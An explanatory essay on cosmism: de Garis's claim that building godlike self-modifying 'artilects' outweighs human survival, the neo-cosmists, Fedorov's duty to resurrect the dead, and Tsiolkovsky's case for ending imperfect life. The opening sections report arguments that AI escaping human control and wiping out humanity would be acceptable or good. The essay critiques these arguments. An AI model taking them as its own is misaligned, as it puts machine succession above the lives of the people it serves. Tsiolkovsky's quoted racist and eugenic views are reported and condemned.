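# The cosmist position that building godlike AI outweighs human survival

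## What the position claims and where its terms come from

Cosmism, in the sense the Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis (born 1947) gave it, is the view that people should build machines of godlike intelligence despite the risk that the machines will exterminate humanity. De Garis calls such a machine an artilect, from "artificial intellect", and expects the dispute over building one to end in a war that kills billions. The word cosmism is older than his use of it and also names two other groups. One is a line of Russian thinkers, beginning with Nikolai Fedorov in the nineteenth century, who wanted humanity to conquer death and spread through space. The other is a circle of present-day futurists who have taken up the Russian name. Neither group shares de Garis's view of human extinction, though the futurists come closer to it than the Russians do.

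### The strongest form, and two weaker ones

De Garis put the view most starkly in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), a short essay for the website KurzweilAI.net. He wrote that, to him, human extinction would be "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects". He granted that this is monstrous "in human terms", but he thought it would be a far greater, "cosmic" tragedy never to create the first true artilect, which he valued at a trillion trillion trillion human beings.

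That sentence ranks two losses, and it goes well beyond much of what people defend under the name of Cosmism. Three claims tend to run together here:

- Artilects would be good to build.
- Artilects are worth a risk of human extinction.
- Artilects are worth human extinction itself.

Someone can think artilects would be splendid and still refuse to build one until it is safe. De Garis rules out this cautious position partly by definition. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), written in May 1989, he accepted that engineers will build clever machines that stay obedient, but he did not count these as artilects. An artilect, as he defines it, experiments on its own structure and keeps whatever it judges an improvement, so nobody can know how it will come to regard people. Anyone who builds one therefore takes a risk. In *The Artilect War* (2001), a book draft, De Garis himself argued that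 a Cosmist by definition favours building artilects, that artilects may later decide to wipe out humanity, and that a Cosmist therefore accepts that risk. He considers artilects dangerous because they are unpredictable, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are to wipe out humanity.

If the value of humanity's survival and the value of artilects can be measured on one scale, accepting a risk of extinction requires a weaker claim about artilects' value than accepting certain extinction. Let H be the value of humanity's survival, A the value that artilects would add, and p the probability that they exterminate humanity. Refusing to build them yields H, while building them yields A + (1 − p)H on average. Building is therefore better when A is greater than pH. If the risk is one in a hundred, artilects need only be worth more than a hundredth of what humanity's survival is worth, but if extinction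 is certain (p = 1), they must be worth more than all of it.

De Garis's valuation is so large that A exceeds pH whatever p is, so his version of the position does not depend on how likely extinction is. Someone with a more modest valuation could accept the small gamble but be appalled by the trade. Anyone who thinks that nobody may risk other people's lives without their agreement will reject both, however large A is.

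The difference matters for the only evidence de Garis offers about public opinion, a show of hands he used to take at the end of his lectures. *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis that shares its title with his book, gives the question as whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe humanity out. Audiences split about evenly, sometimes 60 to 40 one way or the other, though he had at first expected one listener in ten to be a Cosmist. But the question concerned a risk and gave no probability, so each listener presumably supplied one. People who come to a lecture on godlike machines are also an unusual sample. The votes are no evidence that half of humanity, or any particular share of it, would give up the species for an artilect.

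De Garis was himself uneasy with the strongest claim. In the 2001 essay, he called himself both a Cosmist and an opponent of Cosmism. He said a true Cosmist would quietly get on with the work, whereas he was raising the alarm so that humanity could stop the artilects in time if it chose to. But he did not want the work to stop yet, because he thought that for the next thirty years or so brain-like computers would be too useful to suppress.

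### Value for someone, and value from no one's standpoint

The contrast between "human terms" and "cosmic" ones in that essay is the closest de Garis comes to philosophers' distinction between personal and impersonal value. Something has personal value if it is good for someone, as clean water is good for the people who drink it. Impersonal value doesn't depend on anyone benefiting. For example, a person who thinks it would be a pity for a beautiful, lifeless planet to break apart, even though nobody will ever see it, believes that one state of the world can be better than another without being better for anyone.

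Human extinction is bad for people, who die and lose everyone they love. Deciding never to build an artilect harms no artilect, because one that never exists has no life that could have gone better. Some living people would lose out, such as disappointed Cosmists or patients whom a superhuman mind might have cured, but it is hard to argue that their losses outweigh the death of everyone. So if leaving artilects unbuilt is a greater tragedy than extinction, it must be an impersonal one, bad in a way that doesn't depend on harm to anyone. The strongest form of Cosmism therefore requires that impersonal value exists and that it outweighs what happens to actual people.

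The idea that something can be good without being good for anyone is different from the idea that the universe is indifferent to humanity. In the 2001 draft, de Garis asks whether human extinction would matter from the galactic point of view, and answers that the universe would not care. That is presumably true, but the universe would be just as indifferent to artilects, so its indifference is no reason to prefer them to humans. The size and age of the cosmos can make human affairs feel small, but they give no reason to think that something else is worth more. De Garis relies on a further idea to support that claim, capability-centred value, which is the view that a being's worth grows with its intelligence, knowledge or power. A critic can therefore deny that anything is good without being good for someone, or can accept that some things are and still deny that intelligence is the measure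 of worth.

### De Garis and his three camps

De Garis was born in Sydney and took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. By his own account in the 2001 draft, he left Australia at 23, after a psychiatrist's letter got him out of conscription for the Vietnam War, and lived in England and then Belgium, where he worked with computers in industry. At 40 he went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. In 1992 he moved to Japan for eight years, most of them as head of a "Brain Builder Group" at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. He then worked at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, and at Utah State University. By 2008 he was at Xiamen University in China, directing the "China-Brain Project", a four-year project with a budget of 3 million yuan that aimed to assemble an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks.

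His method was evolvable hardware. Some chips take a string of bits that sets their wiring, and de Garis treated these strings as chromosomes. He tested a population of differently wired circuits on a task, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated the process until a circuit did the job. He valued the method because it can produce circuits more complex than any engineer could design or understand. That helps to explain his pessimism about control, since he expected people to build artilects in the same way. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), a mailing-list post about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*, the programmer Hal Finney remarked drily that de Garis had some way to go before his machines took over. By 2000, de Garis reported, he had a machine able to handle nearly 100 million artificial neurons, about a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

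In the 1980s de Garis campaigned in the European media for what he called masculism, men's liberation from supporting wives who did not earn money, and coined a vocabulary for it. He counted more than 150 media appearances and wrote that the campaign had taught him how to push a new ideology, which he was now doing with Cosmism. This history affects how to read his terms, which he made as a campaigner to divide an audience.

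"Artilect" seems to be his own coinage, according to World Wide Words, a website on the English language. It appears in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), his article for *AI Magazine*, where it means an ultraintelligent machine and where he already asks who or what will be the dominant species on Earth. The camps followed in the 1990 paper, in a slightly different form from the later one. Cosmists there are people who would give artilects the freedom to evolve as they wish, and de Garis suggests on their behalf that humanity may have "the moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution". He called their opponents "Terras". The later definitions are simpler:

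- A **Cosmist** favours building artilects despite the risk to humanity.
- A **Terran** opposes building them because they might exterminate humanity.
- A **Cyborgist** wants to become an artilect, by adding to or replacing parts of the human brain.

In his 2008 paper, de Garis calls the members of the last camp "Cyborgs". Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* uses "Cyborgist", which is more useful because it distinguishes the person who wants the change from the half-machine being that results. The camp's place in the scheme was never quite settled. In the glossary of the 2001 draft, Cyborgs can be either a third group or a branch of the Cosmists.

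### One name, three bodies of thought

De Garis took "Cosmist" from the word "cosmos" and gave two reasons for the choice, neither of which mentions the Russian cosmists. In 1990 his reason was that artilects, the godlike machines, would not stay on a provincial little planet when they had trillions of trillions of stars to choose from. By 2001 he was using the name for the outlook of the artilects' supporters, who see the "big picture", in which one species on one planet counts for little.

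Most of the people now called Russian cosmists lived before the term existed. Filosofia, an online encyclopedia of Russian thought, lists Fedorov (1829–1903) as the conventional founder. He taught that humanity has a common task, to master nature and bring all the dead back to life. But the cosmists did not think of themselves as one school, as George M. Young points out in *Navigating Spaceship Earth*. Some were religious philosophers, such as Vladimir Solovyov and Pavel Florensky, and others were scientists, such as the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published some of his philosophy in small booklets between 1914 and 1931. One early Soviet group did call itself by a related name, the Biocosmists. Its manifesto, *Our Affirmations*, available on e-flux, combines immortality and space travel in a single programme.

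Claims about what "the cosmists" believed call for caution, because the grouping came much later than the word. Mapelman (2023) traces the earliest established use of "cosmism" to *Religion and Socialism*, an early twentieth-century work by the Marxist writer Anatoly Lunacharsky. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, dates the emergence of "so-called" Russian cosmism to the 1970s. *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* credits it to participants in memorial readings for Tsiolkovsky in the late 1960s and rejects Fedorov as its ancestor. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, treats the tradition as an invention.

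Russian cosmism gives humanity a far more important role than de Garis does. According to the art journal e-flux, it sees humankind as an active maker of the world, on whom the fate of the universe depends. Fedorov wrote that the creature born on this tiny Earth must become the "resident and master" of other worlds. De Garis also starts from the vastness of space, but he concludes that humanity is negligible.

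The neo-cosmists draw on both the Russian cosmists and de Garis. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and friend of de Garis, says in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) that he chose the term "basically for lack of a better one", because he found that "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" put too much weight on humanity. He traces the word to the Russians, lists de Garis's use after theirs, and finds both broadly in harmony with his own, which is generous given how far apart the two are. Goertzel's Cosmism is a practical philosophy built on joy, growth and choice, and he writes that abolishing humans by force would violate choice. In a hypothetical case, he prefers a joyful world without humans to a static, fascist one with them, but he thinks such a dilemma is extremely unlikely.

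His ally Giulio Prisco, a physicist by training who has worked in aerospace, puts more emphasis on cosmism's Russian roots. In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) stresses the continuity with Fedorov, which he sees in technological resurrection, the hope that future science will bring back the dead. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) agrees that digital life will succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and adds that he expects it to take humans along.

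| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1860s–1903 | Fedorov develops the common task |
| Early 1900s | Lunacharsky uses the word "cosmism" |
| 1914–1931 | Tsiolkovsky publishes philosophical booklets |
| Early 1920s | The Biocosmists issue their manifesto |
| Late 1960s–1970s | Soviet writers assemble "Russian cosmism" as a tradition |
| 1988 | The roboticist Hans Moravec describes machines as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* |
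| 1989–1990 | De Garis introduces the artilect, then the Cosmists and their opponents |
| 2001 | De Garis ranks the loss of humanity below the failure to build artilects |
| 2005 | *The Artilect War* appears as a book |
| 2008 | De Garis sets out three camps in his conference paper |
| 2010 | Goertzel publishes *A Cosmist Manifesto* |
| 2013–2026 | Technology executives and AI researchers make similar claims about machine successors, and critics answer them |
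| 2024 | Prisco aligns neo-cosmism with effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI at full speed |

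## Fedorov's duty to resurrect every ancestor, 1860s to 1903

Nikolai Fedorov, whom later writers regarded as the founder of Russian cosmism, was a Moscow librarian who wrote constantly but published almost nothing. He held that the living owe their lives to the dead and therefore have a duty to physically resurrect all of them through science. He thought no other goal could unite humanity.

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin and a woman of the minor nobility. *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History* (Medzibrodszky, 2014) quotes a scrap of paper that a disciple found after Fedorov's death and took to be a childhood memory. It mentions the black bread that peasants ate in a famine year, the child's horror at learning that people shoot each other in war, and the discovery that kin can be strangers. Hunger, war and estrangement between kin remained his subjects.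 He left his lyceum in Odessa without sitting the final examinations, taught history and geography in provincial schools from 1854 to 1868, and then worked in Moscow libraries, including twenty-four years at the Rumyantsev Museum. He was known for giving his salary to the poor, and he refused to be photographed because he thought faces should be portrayed only in icons.

Fedorov gave his first spoken accounts of his ideas in 1851 and wrote long ones in the second half of the 1870s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*. Two disciples, Nikolai Peterson and Vladimir Kozhevnikov, edited his papers after his death and published two volumes, in 1906 and 1913, as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The first volume had a print run of under five hundred copies, marked "Not for sale".

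### From a debt to a common task

Fedorov's argument starts from kinship. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he thought that citizens and comrades can be replaced but loved ones cannot, and that remembering the dead is no substitute for having them alive. People who love their ancestors therefore grieve that they are dead, and he thought this grief obliges people to bring them back.

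Fedorov's main work, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* (*The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship*), makes this argument against scholars. Historians and naturalists already resurrect the past, he wrote, but only in thought. They collect bones and documents and assemble a picture of a universal march towards death. Anyone who saw that picture and could do nothing to help would find it a torment. Scholars can bear it, he added, because their position requires them to have a mind but neither a heart nor a will.

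Fedorov then denied that death is inevitable. He thought nature kills because it is blind and nobody directs it. In *The Museum, Its Meaning and Mission*, which appeared in English in 2015, he wrote that people cannot hold on to life or restore it because they have never established control over nature. He likened the complaint that nature allows no such control to the old complaint that it had barred people from crossing the oceans, which held until Columbus crossed one. The comparison shows that people can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about restoring life, because Columbus did not have to recover anything that had been destroyed.

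The duty falls on everyone, because everyone dies and everyone has parents. Fedorov claimed that all the living can unite only by giving life back to all the dead, and that no eloquence or art could unite them without this. He also held that the living cannot become immortal unless they resurrect the dead. This claim seems more moral than biological, in that a generation that kept eternal life for itself would have failed the people who gave it life.

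### Resurrection received and resurrection carried out

Russian has two words for resurrection that differ by one letter. *Voskresenie* means rising from the dead, and *voskreshenie* means raising someone else from the dead. Medzibrodszky translates them as passive and active resurrection. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, explains the difference through two scenes in the Gospels. Christ's own rising is as far beyond human power as the creation of the world from nothing. But when Christ raises Lazarus, he restores a man who had died, and Fedorov took this as the pattern for human work. God would still raise the dead, but through people. Fedorov also read the commandment not to kill as a command to raise the dead, because he thought a person who only refrains from killing is still guilty.

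Fedorov believed that God could raise the dead without human help. He wrote that God will do so if people fail to unite, but that this resurrection will save only the elect and bring the rest eternal punishment. He believed this literally, so he thought humanity had to choose between a resurrection that saves everyone and one that condemns most people.

Fedorov's project begins with what he called the regulation of nature, which means using reason to direct a blind force. Weather comes first because it causes famine. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) connects his project to the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. Fedorov welcomed early experiments in making rain. He wanted the world's armies to use their weapons to control the weather, which he thought would also remove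 the causes of war. Regulation would later extend to solar energy, the movement of the Earth and finally the human body.

Fedorov described the institutions for gathering the dead in more detail than the technique for resurrecting them. Cemeteries would return to the centre of each settlement, surrounded by schools, a museum and an observatory. Peasants would have land, because he saw the soil as the dust of their ancestors and so the material for resurrecting them. A science "guided by the sensitive heart of sons" would search for the scattered particles. He proposed that Russia and England jointly send an expedition to the Pamir mountains, where he believed the forefathers of all peoples lay, and bring their bones to Moscow. He thought modern science had so far only taken things apart, but he considered this a necessary stage before putting them back together.

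Some of the particles would no longer be on Earth. In George M. Young's account, Fedorov imagined research teams travelling to the Moon, the planets and more distant places to recover them. Space travel would also give the resurrected somewhere to live. Demographers usually estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, compared with about 8 billion alive now, and in Fedorov's scheme nobody would die again. A museum caption on Google Arts & Culture describes reunited families who populate other planets and spread "divine" life through the universe. They might need different bodies to live there, which science would supply. Fedorov also wanted the resurrected generations to have something to do. He wrote that they would unite all the worlds and that an infinite field would open for their joint activity.

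### Progress as hell

Fedorov hated progress, though most people who hope that science will conquer death regard themselves as its friends. By progress he meant the process in which the new pushes out the old, and he took the great commercial exhibitions of his century as its emblem. Chepurin and Dubilet collect his harshest passages on the subject, in which he calls progress a generation's "self-elevation" over those before it and says it makes sons the judges of their fathers. He also says that it brings the most suffering while people chase the most pleasure. He calls it "true hell" and says the truly human task is to lead its victims out.

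Fedorov preferred the museum to the exhibition. He thought that if an age that values only what is useful still preserves useless things in museums, its conscience is not quite dead. He recalled a story in Herodotus about Egyptian debtors who pledged their fathers' mummies as security for loans, which lenders accepted because a son was certain to pay to get his father back. He feared that later generations would care too little about their fathers for such a pledge to be worth anything. He wrote that a society without any sense of kinship would be an anthill, though an anthill is also capable of "progress".

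Fedorov also saw the museum as the opposite of a court. He wanted history to restore people without judging them, whereas Hegel had called world history a court of judgment. Fedorov wrote that only those who want revenge will find no comfort in a museum, because it cannot punish. In his cosmism, therefore, no generation may leave an earlier one behind, however great its achievements, and their cleverness gives the living no higher claim to life than the dead have.

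Fedorov's charge that the living elevate themselves above the dead is partly sound. Some of the comforts of the living came from other people's deaths, and he had in mind the miners whose convict-like labour underground supplied industry with coal and iron. But a doctor who learns to cure a disease takes nothing from the people who died of it earlier. Fedorov's charge does not distinguish between taking from the dead and simply living after them.

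His remedy would also end the birth of new people, which he hardly counted as a drawback. He wanted people to convert "unconscious, involuntary birth" into universal resurrection, so that new generations would no longer arrive and replace the old. Nobody who has ever lived would lose by this, but anyone who thinks that new lives are good in themselves, whether or not their absence harms anyone, will think that Fedorov's plan gives up those lives for the sake of the dead.

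### Can the living owe this to the dead?

The philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to the dead, because they no longer exist to suffer it. If so, it is hard to see whom the living would wrong by failing to resurrect the dead. Yet most people think that a promise to a dying man still binds after he dies. One explanation, which the philosopher George Pitcher defended in 1984, is that the duty is owed to the man as he was when alive. Fedorov can accept this explanation, because the duty he describes is owed to particular people who once lived and whose lives were cut short, unlike people who never existed.

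Gratitude for life does not easily justify a duty this large. A debt to a dead person ordinarily passes to the heirs, but here the heirs are the debtors. Most parents did not have children on the understanding that the children would one day revive them. And a child who died at six gave life to nobody, so gratitude for life cannot explain why anyone must bring that child back. Fedorov based the wider duty on kinship. He held that all people descend from a common forefather and that each is a son of all the dead fathers. One could add that a mother restored to life without her child would not have got back the life she lost.

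If resurrection is impossible, nobody can have a duty to carry it out, and Fedorov's premises support at most a duty to investigate it. That duty is less eccentric than it sounds, because its first stages, such as preventing drought and disease, would help the living anyway. Later stages would force a choice between feeding a village and searching for its ancestors.

A more serious difficulty is whether a reassembled ancestor would be the same person. Fedorov conceded that bones alone cannot prove this, and that they must take on flesh and a consciousness must appear in the body and testify who it is. But a replica with the right memories would give the same testimony, and so would two replicas made from one set of records. Requiring the original particles would rule out some duplicates, but the same particles have belonged to many people. Fedorov observed that the dust of ancestors becomes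 the food of their descendants, and a particle that was part of a grandfather and later part of his granddaughter cannot go back to both.

As an Orthodox Christian, Fedorov could answer that a soul returns to the body and makes it the same person. But then no science could carry out the decisive step in active resurrection.

The dead have not consented to resurrection, either. But nobody consents to being born, and doctors revive unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want it. That assumption seems fair for someone who died young in an epidemic. It is much weaker for someone who longed for release from rebirth, or who died hoping for heaven and would wake up on another planet. Fedorov's best reply is that people who welcomed death were escaping hunger, illness or loneliness, which the common task would abolish. This is probably true of many of them. To respect the others,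 he would have to let them die again if they chose, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that treats death itself as the enemy.

### One task for everybody

Fedorov denied that anyone had a right to opt out of the duty to resurrect. He thought absolute individual freedom was only the right to live by one's whims, and that astronomers, like all scientists, "have no right to avoid an obligation to serve". He calls participation "the duty of all, without exception" in extracts from a 1990 translation included in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*.

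Fedorov wanted love to make people long for this duty, and did not intend to impose it by force. His model for society was the Christian Trinity, three persons united as closely as possible without outside compulsion. He contrasted it with a society built like an organism, in which a few people are the head, everyone else is the hands, and only violence can hold them together. He also refused to call a society adult while it needed surveillance, coercion and punishment.

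Fedorov's plans for reaching that society look less gentle. He suggested that the common task could begin with universal conscription, which he considered the best means of breaking down caste in India. Everyone would have to visit the great temple-museum in the Kremlin at least once. Russia and the Slavs would lead, while England stood for nearly everything he opposed. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov places him, in part, among the precursors of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet reject this reading because it overlooks Fedorov's refusal to put the living first and his critique of politics. But putting the dead first does not protect the living from being conscripted on the dead's behalf. Fedorov's finished society has no compulsion because it has no dissenters, and he says little about what should happen to someone who fully understands the task and still declines.

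### Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Solovyov

Three of the most famous Russians of the age took Fedorov seriously, but none simply adopted his project. Tolstoy admired Fedorov. Semenova, in *Об одном религиозно-философском диалоге* (*On a Religious-Philosophical Dialogue*), quotes an 1887 letter in which the poet Afanasy Fet reminded Fedorov that Tolstoy had said he was proud to live at the same time as such a person. According to Medzibrodszky, however, Tolstoy could never accept Fedorov's ideas. He did try to explain them to others. Jędrysko (2014), in *Jak wymazać śmierć z kart historii?* (*How to Erase Death from the Pages of History?*), repeats the philosopher Lev Shestov's story that the Moscow Psychological Society laughed at Tolstoy when he presented them. Fedorov complained that Tolstoy wanted people to return to the land only in order to give up riches, when they should return to the ashes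 of their ancestors.

Dostoevsky learned of Fedorov's ideas from Peterson, who did not name his teacher. In March 1878 he wrote back to ask whether this thinker meant a literal, bodily resurrection or only an allegory. He added that he and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov believed in a real resurrection that would take place on Earth. Fedorov's reply grew into his main work, but Dostoevsky died in 1881, before it was finished, so he knew only a secondhand outline of the ideas he sympathized with. One can also believe that the dead will rise on Earth and still leave their resurrection to God, which Fedorov considered a failure of duty.

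In the early 1880s, Solovyov wrote to Fedorov that he accepted the project unconditionally and regarded him as his teacher and spiritual father. In a later letter he raised what may be the best objection to it. He argued that physical revival cannot be the goal in itself, because reviving people while humanity is still at the stage of cannibalism, with people striving to devour one another, would be neither possible nor desirable. A revived murderer would still be a murderer, and might live on the same planet as his victim.

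Fedorov's premises allow several replies. He blamed enmity largely on death and the scarcity that goes with it, so people who no longer had to displace each other would have less to fight over. The living would also have to become brothers before they could resurrect anyone, so the first of the dead to return would find a society already at peace. The resurrected would then join the work. Fedorov wrote that in re-creating others we re-create ourselves, and the duty has no exceptions, so a revived tyrant would have to resurrect his parents and perhaps help his victims.

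This works best for people whom hunger or fear had made cruel. Some people enjoy cruelty, and abolishing death would give them unlimited time for it. Fedorov did think the common task includes giving people abilities they lack, and one might extend that to conscience. But that would make the problem of identity worse. If the workers of the resurrection repair a man's character before they wake him, they have decided which parts of him deserve to come back. That looks very much like sons judging their fathers, which Fedorov condemned. They would do better to wake the man as he was and try to persuade him to change, though that may fail.

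### Later readers

Early critics were less concerned about the resurrection of murderers than about God's role. Medzibrodszky reconstructs two disputes in which Peterson defended his late teacher, one with the philosopher Evgeny Trubetskoy and one with the young theologian S. A. Golovanenko, who published a series of articles in 1913 and 1914. Both disputes were about whether Fedorov had left God anything to do or had made salvation a purely human enterprise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Christian thinkers have been Fedorov's harshest critics, while some materialists have been quite favourable.

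Stalin's government banned Fedorov's work, but followers such as Nikolai Setnitsky, in Harbin, China, kept it alive. When Marxism-Leninism collapsed, Russian readers went back to pre-revolutionary thinkers, and Fedorov's work returned to bookshelves under the label "Russian cosmism." Medzibrodszky considers the label too vague to help in understanding him.

Fedorov's influence is broad but fairly shallow. The Internet Encyclopedia describes him as a mentor of the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later drew up plans for life in space, and links the renewed interest in him to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Giulio Prisco's technological resurrection is a recent descendant of Fedorov's idea. Chepurin and Dubilet find him a minor but recurring reference in debates on immortality and geo-engineering, and think his admirers there have missed his point. They read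 him mainly as a critic of capitalism and empire whose hopes for the Russian peasant commune were close to those of the later Marx, and they see his common task as a communism that includes the dead. His writing on landless peasants and colonial India supports this reading, though in the same pages he gives the Slavs a special mission to unite mankind.

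## Tsiolkovsky and the early Soviet cosmists on life in space, 1903 to 1935

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, worked out how a rocket could reach space, but he wrote far more about why anyone should go there. He believed that all matter can feel and that every atom passes through endless lives. He concluded that the universe should contain only happy, perfected beings, and that imperfect and suffering life should come to a painless end.

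There is little evidence that Fedorov set Tsiolkovsky on this path. As a teenager in Moscow, Tsiolkovsky used a library where Fedorov worked, and according to his published autobiography, the two met. But Siddiqi points out that in the pencil manuscript, Tsiolkovsky wrote only that he had noticed Fedorov. He credited the novelist Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket article appeared in 1903, five years after he wrote it, according to *Pioneers of Rocket Technology Selected Works*. In its central equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second, a figure that the European Space Agency (ESA, 2003) credits to him. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of roughly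 4.5 kilometres per second. Even ignoring the effects of gravity and air resistance on the ascent, such a rocket would need about six times as much mass at launch as on reaching orbit.

### From feeling atoms to a happy universe

Tsiolkovsky's main philosophical work is *The Monism of the Universe*, which he published at his own expense in 1925 and again in 1931, in editions of two thousand copies. Monism here means that everything consists of one kind of substance. He restated the argument many times, and the shorter late pieces are often clearer. Several of them appear in Tsiolkovsky's *The Cosmic Philosophy* (2024), a selection in proofread machine translation. Another is Tsiolkovsky's *Citizens of the Universe* (1933). Together they give an argument in five steps:

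1. All matter is of one kind, and some of it, in living bodies, plainly feels. The rest must therefore be able to feel as well.
2. Atoms outlast the bodies they belong to. Stars and planets break up and form again, so every atom will sooner or later become part of a living creature, and will do so countless times.
3. An atom in a stone or a star feels practically nothing and does not notice time. Billions of years between two lives pass in no time at all for it, and its lives merge into one.
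4. How good that long life is depends on what creatures the universe contains. If all of them are happy, an atom will be happy wherever it ends up.
5. Every atom, including those now in a human body, therefore stands to gain if suffering and imperfect creatures disappear and perfected ones take their place.

Tsiolkovsky did not think that atoms have thoughts. In *Theorems of Life* (2015), an addendum to the *Monism* from 1928–30, he compares an atom to a gramophone record, which makes sound only when something sets it going. A brain sets the atom going. He also compares the atom to a sleepy traveller who crosses an endless desert and occasionally stays at a hotel, good or bad. He thought that larger and more complex brains widen the range of both joy and suffering, so a fish feels more than an insect and a human more than a fish. Intelligence matters in this scheme because it affects what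 a creature can feel and gives some creatures the power to abolish suffering.

Tsiolkovsky wanted perfected beings to live in space because the Earth catches only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. In a 1929 booklet he estimated that the whole solar system could support two billion times as much life as the Earth does. In excerpts from the *Monism* that the blogger plawiuk (2021) posted as *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe*, he predicts that organisms living in open space and feeding directly on sunlight will come to prevail. He expects them to fill the solar system and then spread to other suns.

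### What the perfected do to primitive worlds

Tsiolkovsky thought most of this had already happened elsewhere. In the essay of May 1935 that opens the 2024 selection, he estimated that a million billion or more planets had life at least as advanced as the Earth's. He wrote that some were billions of years older, and that for their inhabitants a trip between planets was like a railway journey. When they reach a young world with primitive animals, they "destroy it as much as possible without suffering" and settle their own kind there. Tsiolkovsky asked whether this was cruel, and answered that the animals would otherwise have gone on tearing one another apart for millions of years.

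The English wording could mean that the visitors destroy as much as they can or that they cause as little pain as they can. The second reading fits better, because Tsiolkovsky immediately defends them against the charge of cruelty. How they eliminate imperfect life is less clear. In 1933 he wrote that everything imperfect must go, but without cruelty, by stopping it from reproducing. In his preface to a 1991 edition of *The Cause of the Cosmos*, M. N. Belgorodsky interprets the whole doctrine this way, saying that the perfected pamper the creatures they find for the rest of their lives and only prevent them from having offspring. The 1935 essay doesn't quite fit that interpretation, because its visitors end all suffering "in a few years, even days", and animals that stop breeding don't die out in days. Either Tsiolkovsky was writing loosely or he also had some kind of painless killing in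 mind.

An obvious problem for the theory is that the Earth is full of suffering and nobody has come to end it. Tsiolkovsky replied that perfected populations sometimes decline and need renewing, and that a few late-developing planets may produce better beings than any before them. In his account, the older civilizations leave those planets alone, including the Earth. This makes the theory very hard to test, because the only inhabited planet anyone can examine is supposed to be an exception. It also weakens the case for clearing the other planets. If primitive life can develop into something better than the perfected beings, the older civilizations lose that possibility whenever they destroy it, and they would need to know in advance which planets to spare.

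### What he wanted for humans

Tsiolkovsky expected humans to become superior beings, and he did not want anyone to wipe out humanity to make room for others. In 1935 he wrote that over a billion years everything as imperfect as present-day plants, animals and people would vanish from the Earth, but the beings that remained would be humanity's descendants. He thought artificial selection would replace natural selection and keep improving the quality of people once their number had reached its limit.

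In practice this meant deciding who could have children. Siddiqi quotes his 1928 call for a battle against the procreation of "defective people and animals", and Belgorodsky reports that he recommended leaving "criminal elements" without offspring. He had gone further in a piece he finished in 1918, writing that he did not wish to live "the life of the lowest races" and giving Black people, Indians and Papuans as examples. He concluded that the good of every atom required these peoples to become extinct. This is the same argument as the one about animals on distant planets. He thought that a Papuan's life was wretched and that his atoms might end up in a Papuan, so he had a selfish reason to want no more Papuans.

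When Tsiolkovsky named a method for humans, it was a ban on having children. He could be gentle about individuals, and wrote in 1928 that people lost in superstition deserve the mercy and patience shown to the sick. But forced childlessness is a grave injury to someone who wants a family, even if it causes no physical pain, and he seems not to have counted it as cruelty. Belgorodsky, an admirer, considers this an ethical error and blames the class morality of the period. Siddiqi connects it with the eugenics then fashionable in Western Europe and America.

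Tsiolkovsky's own ranking of human worth shows how unreliable such judgements can be. In *Evaluation of People*, a short piece from 1934, he complained that the greatest minds tend to die without offspring and listed Galileo and Mendeleev among them, though both men had children.

### Does the argument need feeling atoms?

Someone who thinks suffering is bad wherever it occurs can reach Tsiolkovsky's conclusion without the first four steps. But his claim that atoms feel gives selfish people a reason to care about distant creatures. It also makes replacement seem to have no victims, because the atoms move from a bad life to a good one. If the animal itself is what matters, it loses its life or its chance to have young, and strangers enjoy the benefit.

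Tsiolkovsky's arguments that all matter can feel are weak. The first assumes that whatever is true of some matter must be true of all matter, but some matter is magnetic or liquid and some is not, although it all consists of the same particles. He also observed that matter flows through an animal like water through a river, and that lifeless food comes to life when it enters a body, which suggests that feeling depends on how matter is arranged. In his second argument, he went from humans through fish and bacteria to the chemical elements and claimed that there was no point at which feeling could stop. But feeling could stop somewhere along the way even if there is no exact point where it does, just as some men are bald although the loss of no single hair makes a man bald.

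Tsiolkovsky could have relied on a weaker premise, that any atom can become part of something that feels. The *Monism* excerpts even say that sensitivity ceases at death. But his argument does require that the atom be the one whose happiness counts, which has strange results. According to *Theorems of Life*, a body changes its atoms hundreds of times, so the atoms in an old woman never lived through the childhood she remembers. Tsiolkovsky accepted this and offered it as a comfort, since her body will be made of other atoms when she dies. But it ruins his appeal to self-interest. A reader of his pamphlet has memories and plans, which an atom lacks. If the reader is a pattern of atoms, death ends that pattern, and any joy those atoms take part in on another planet a trillion years later belongs to someone else.

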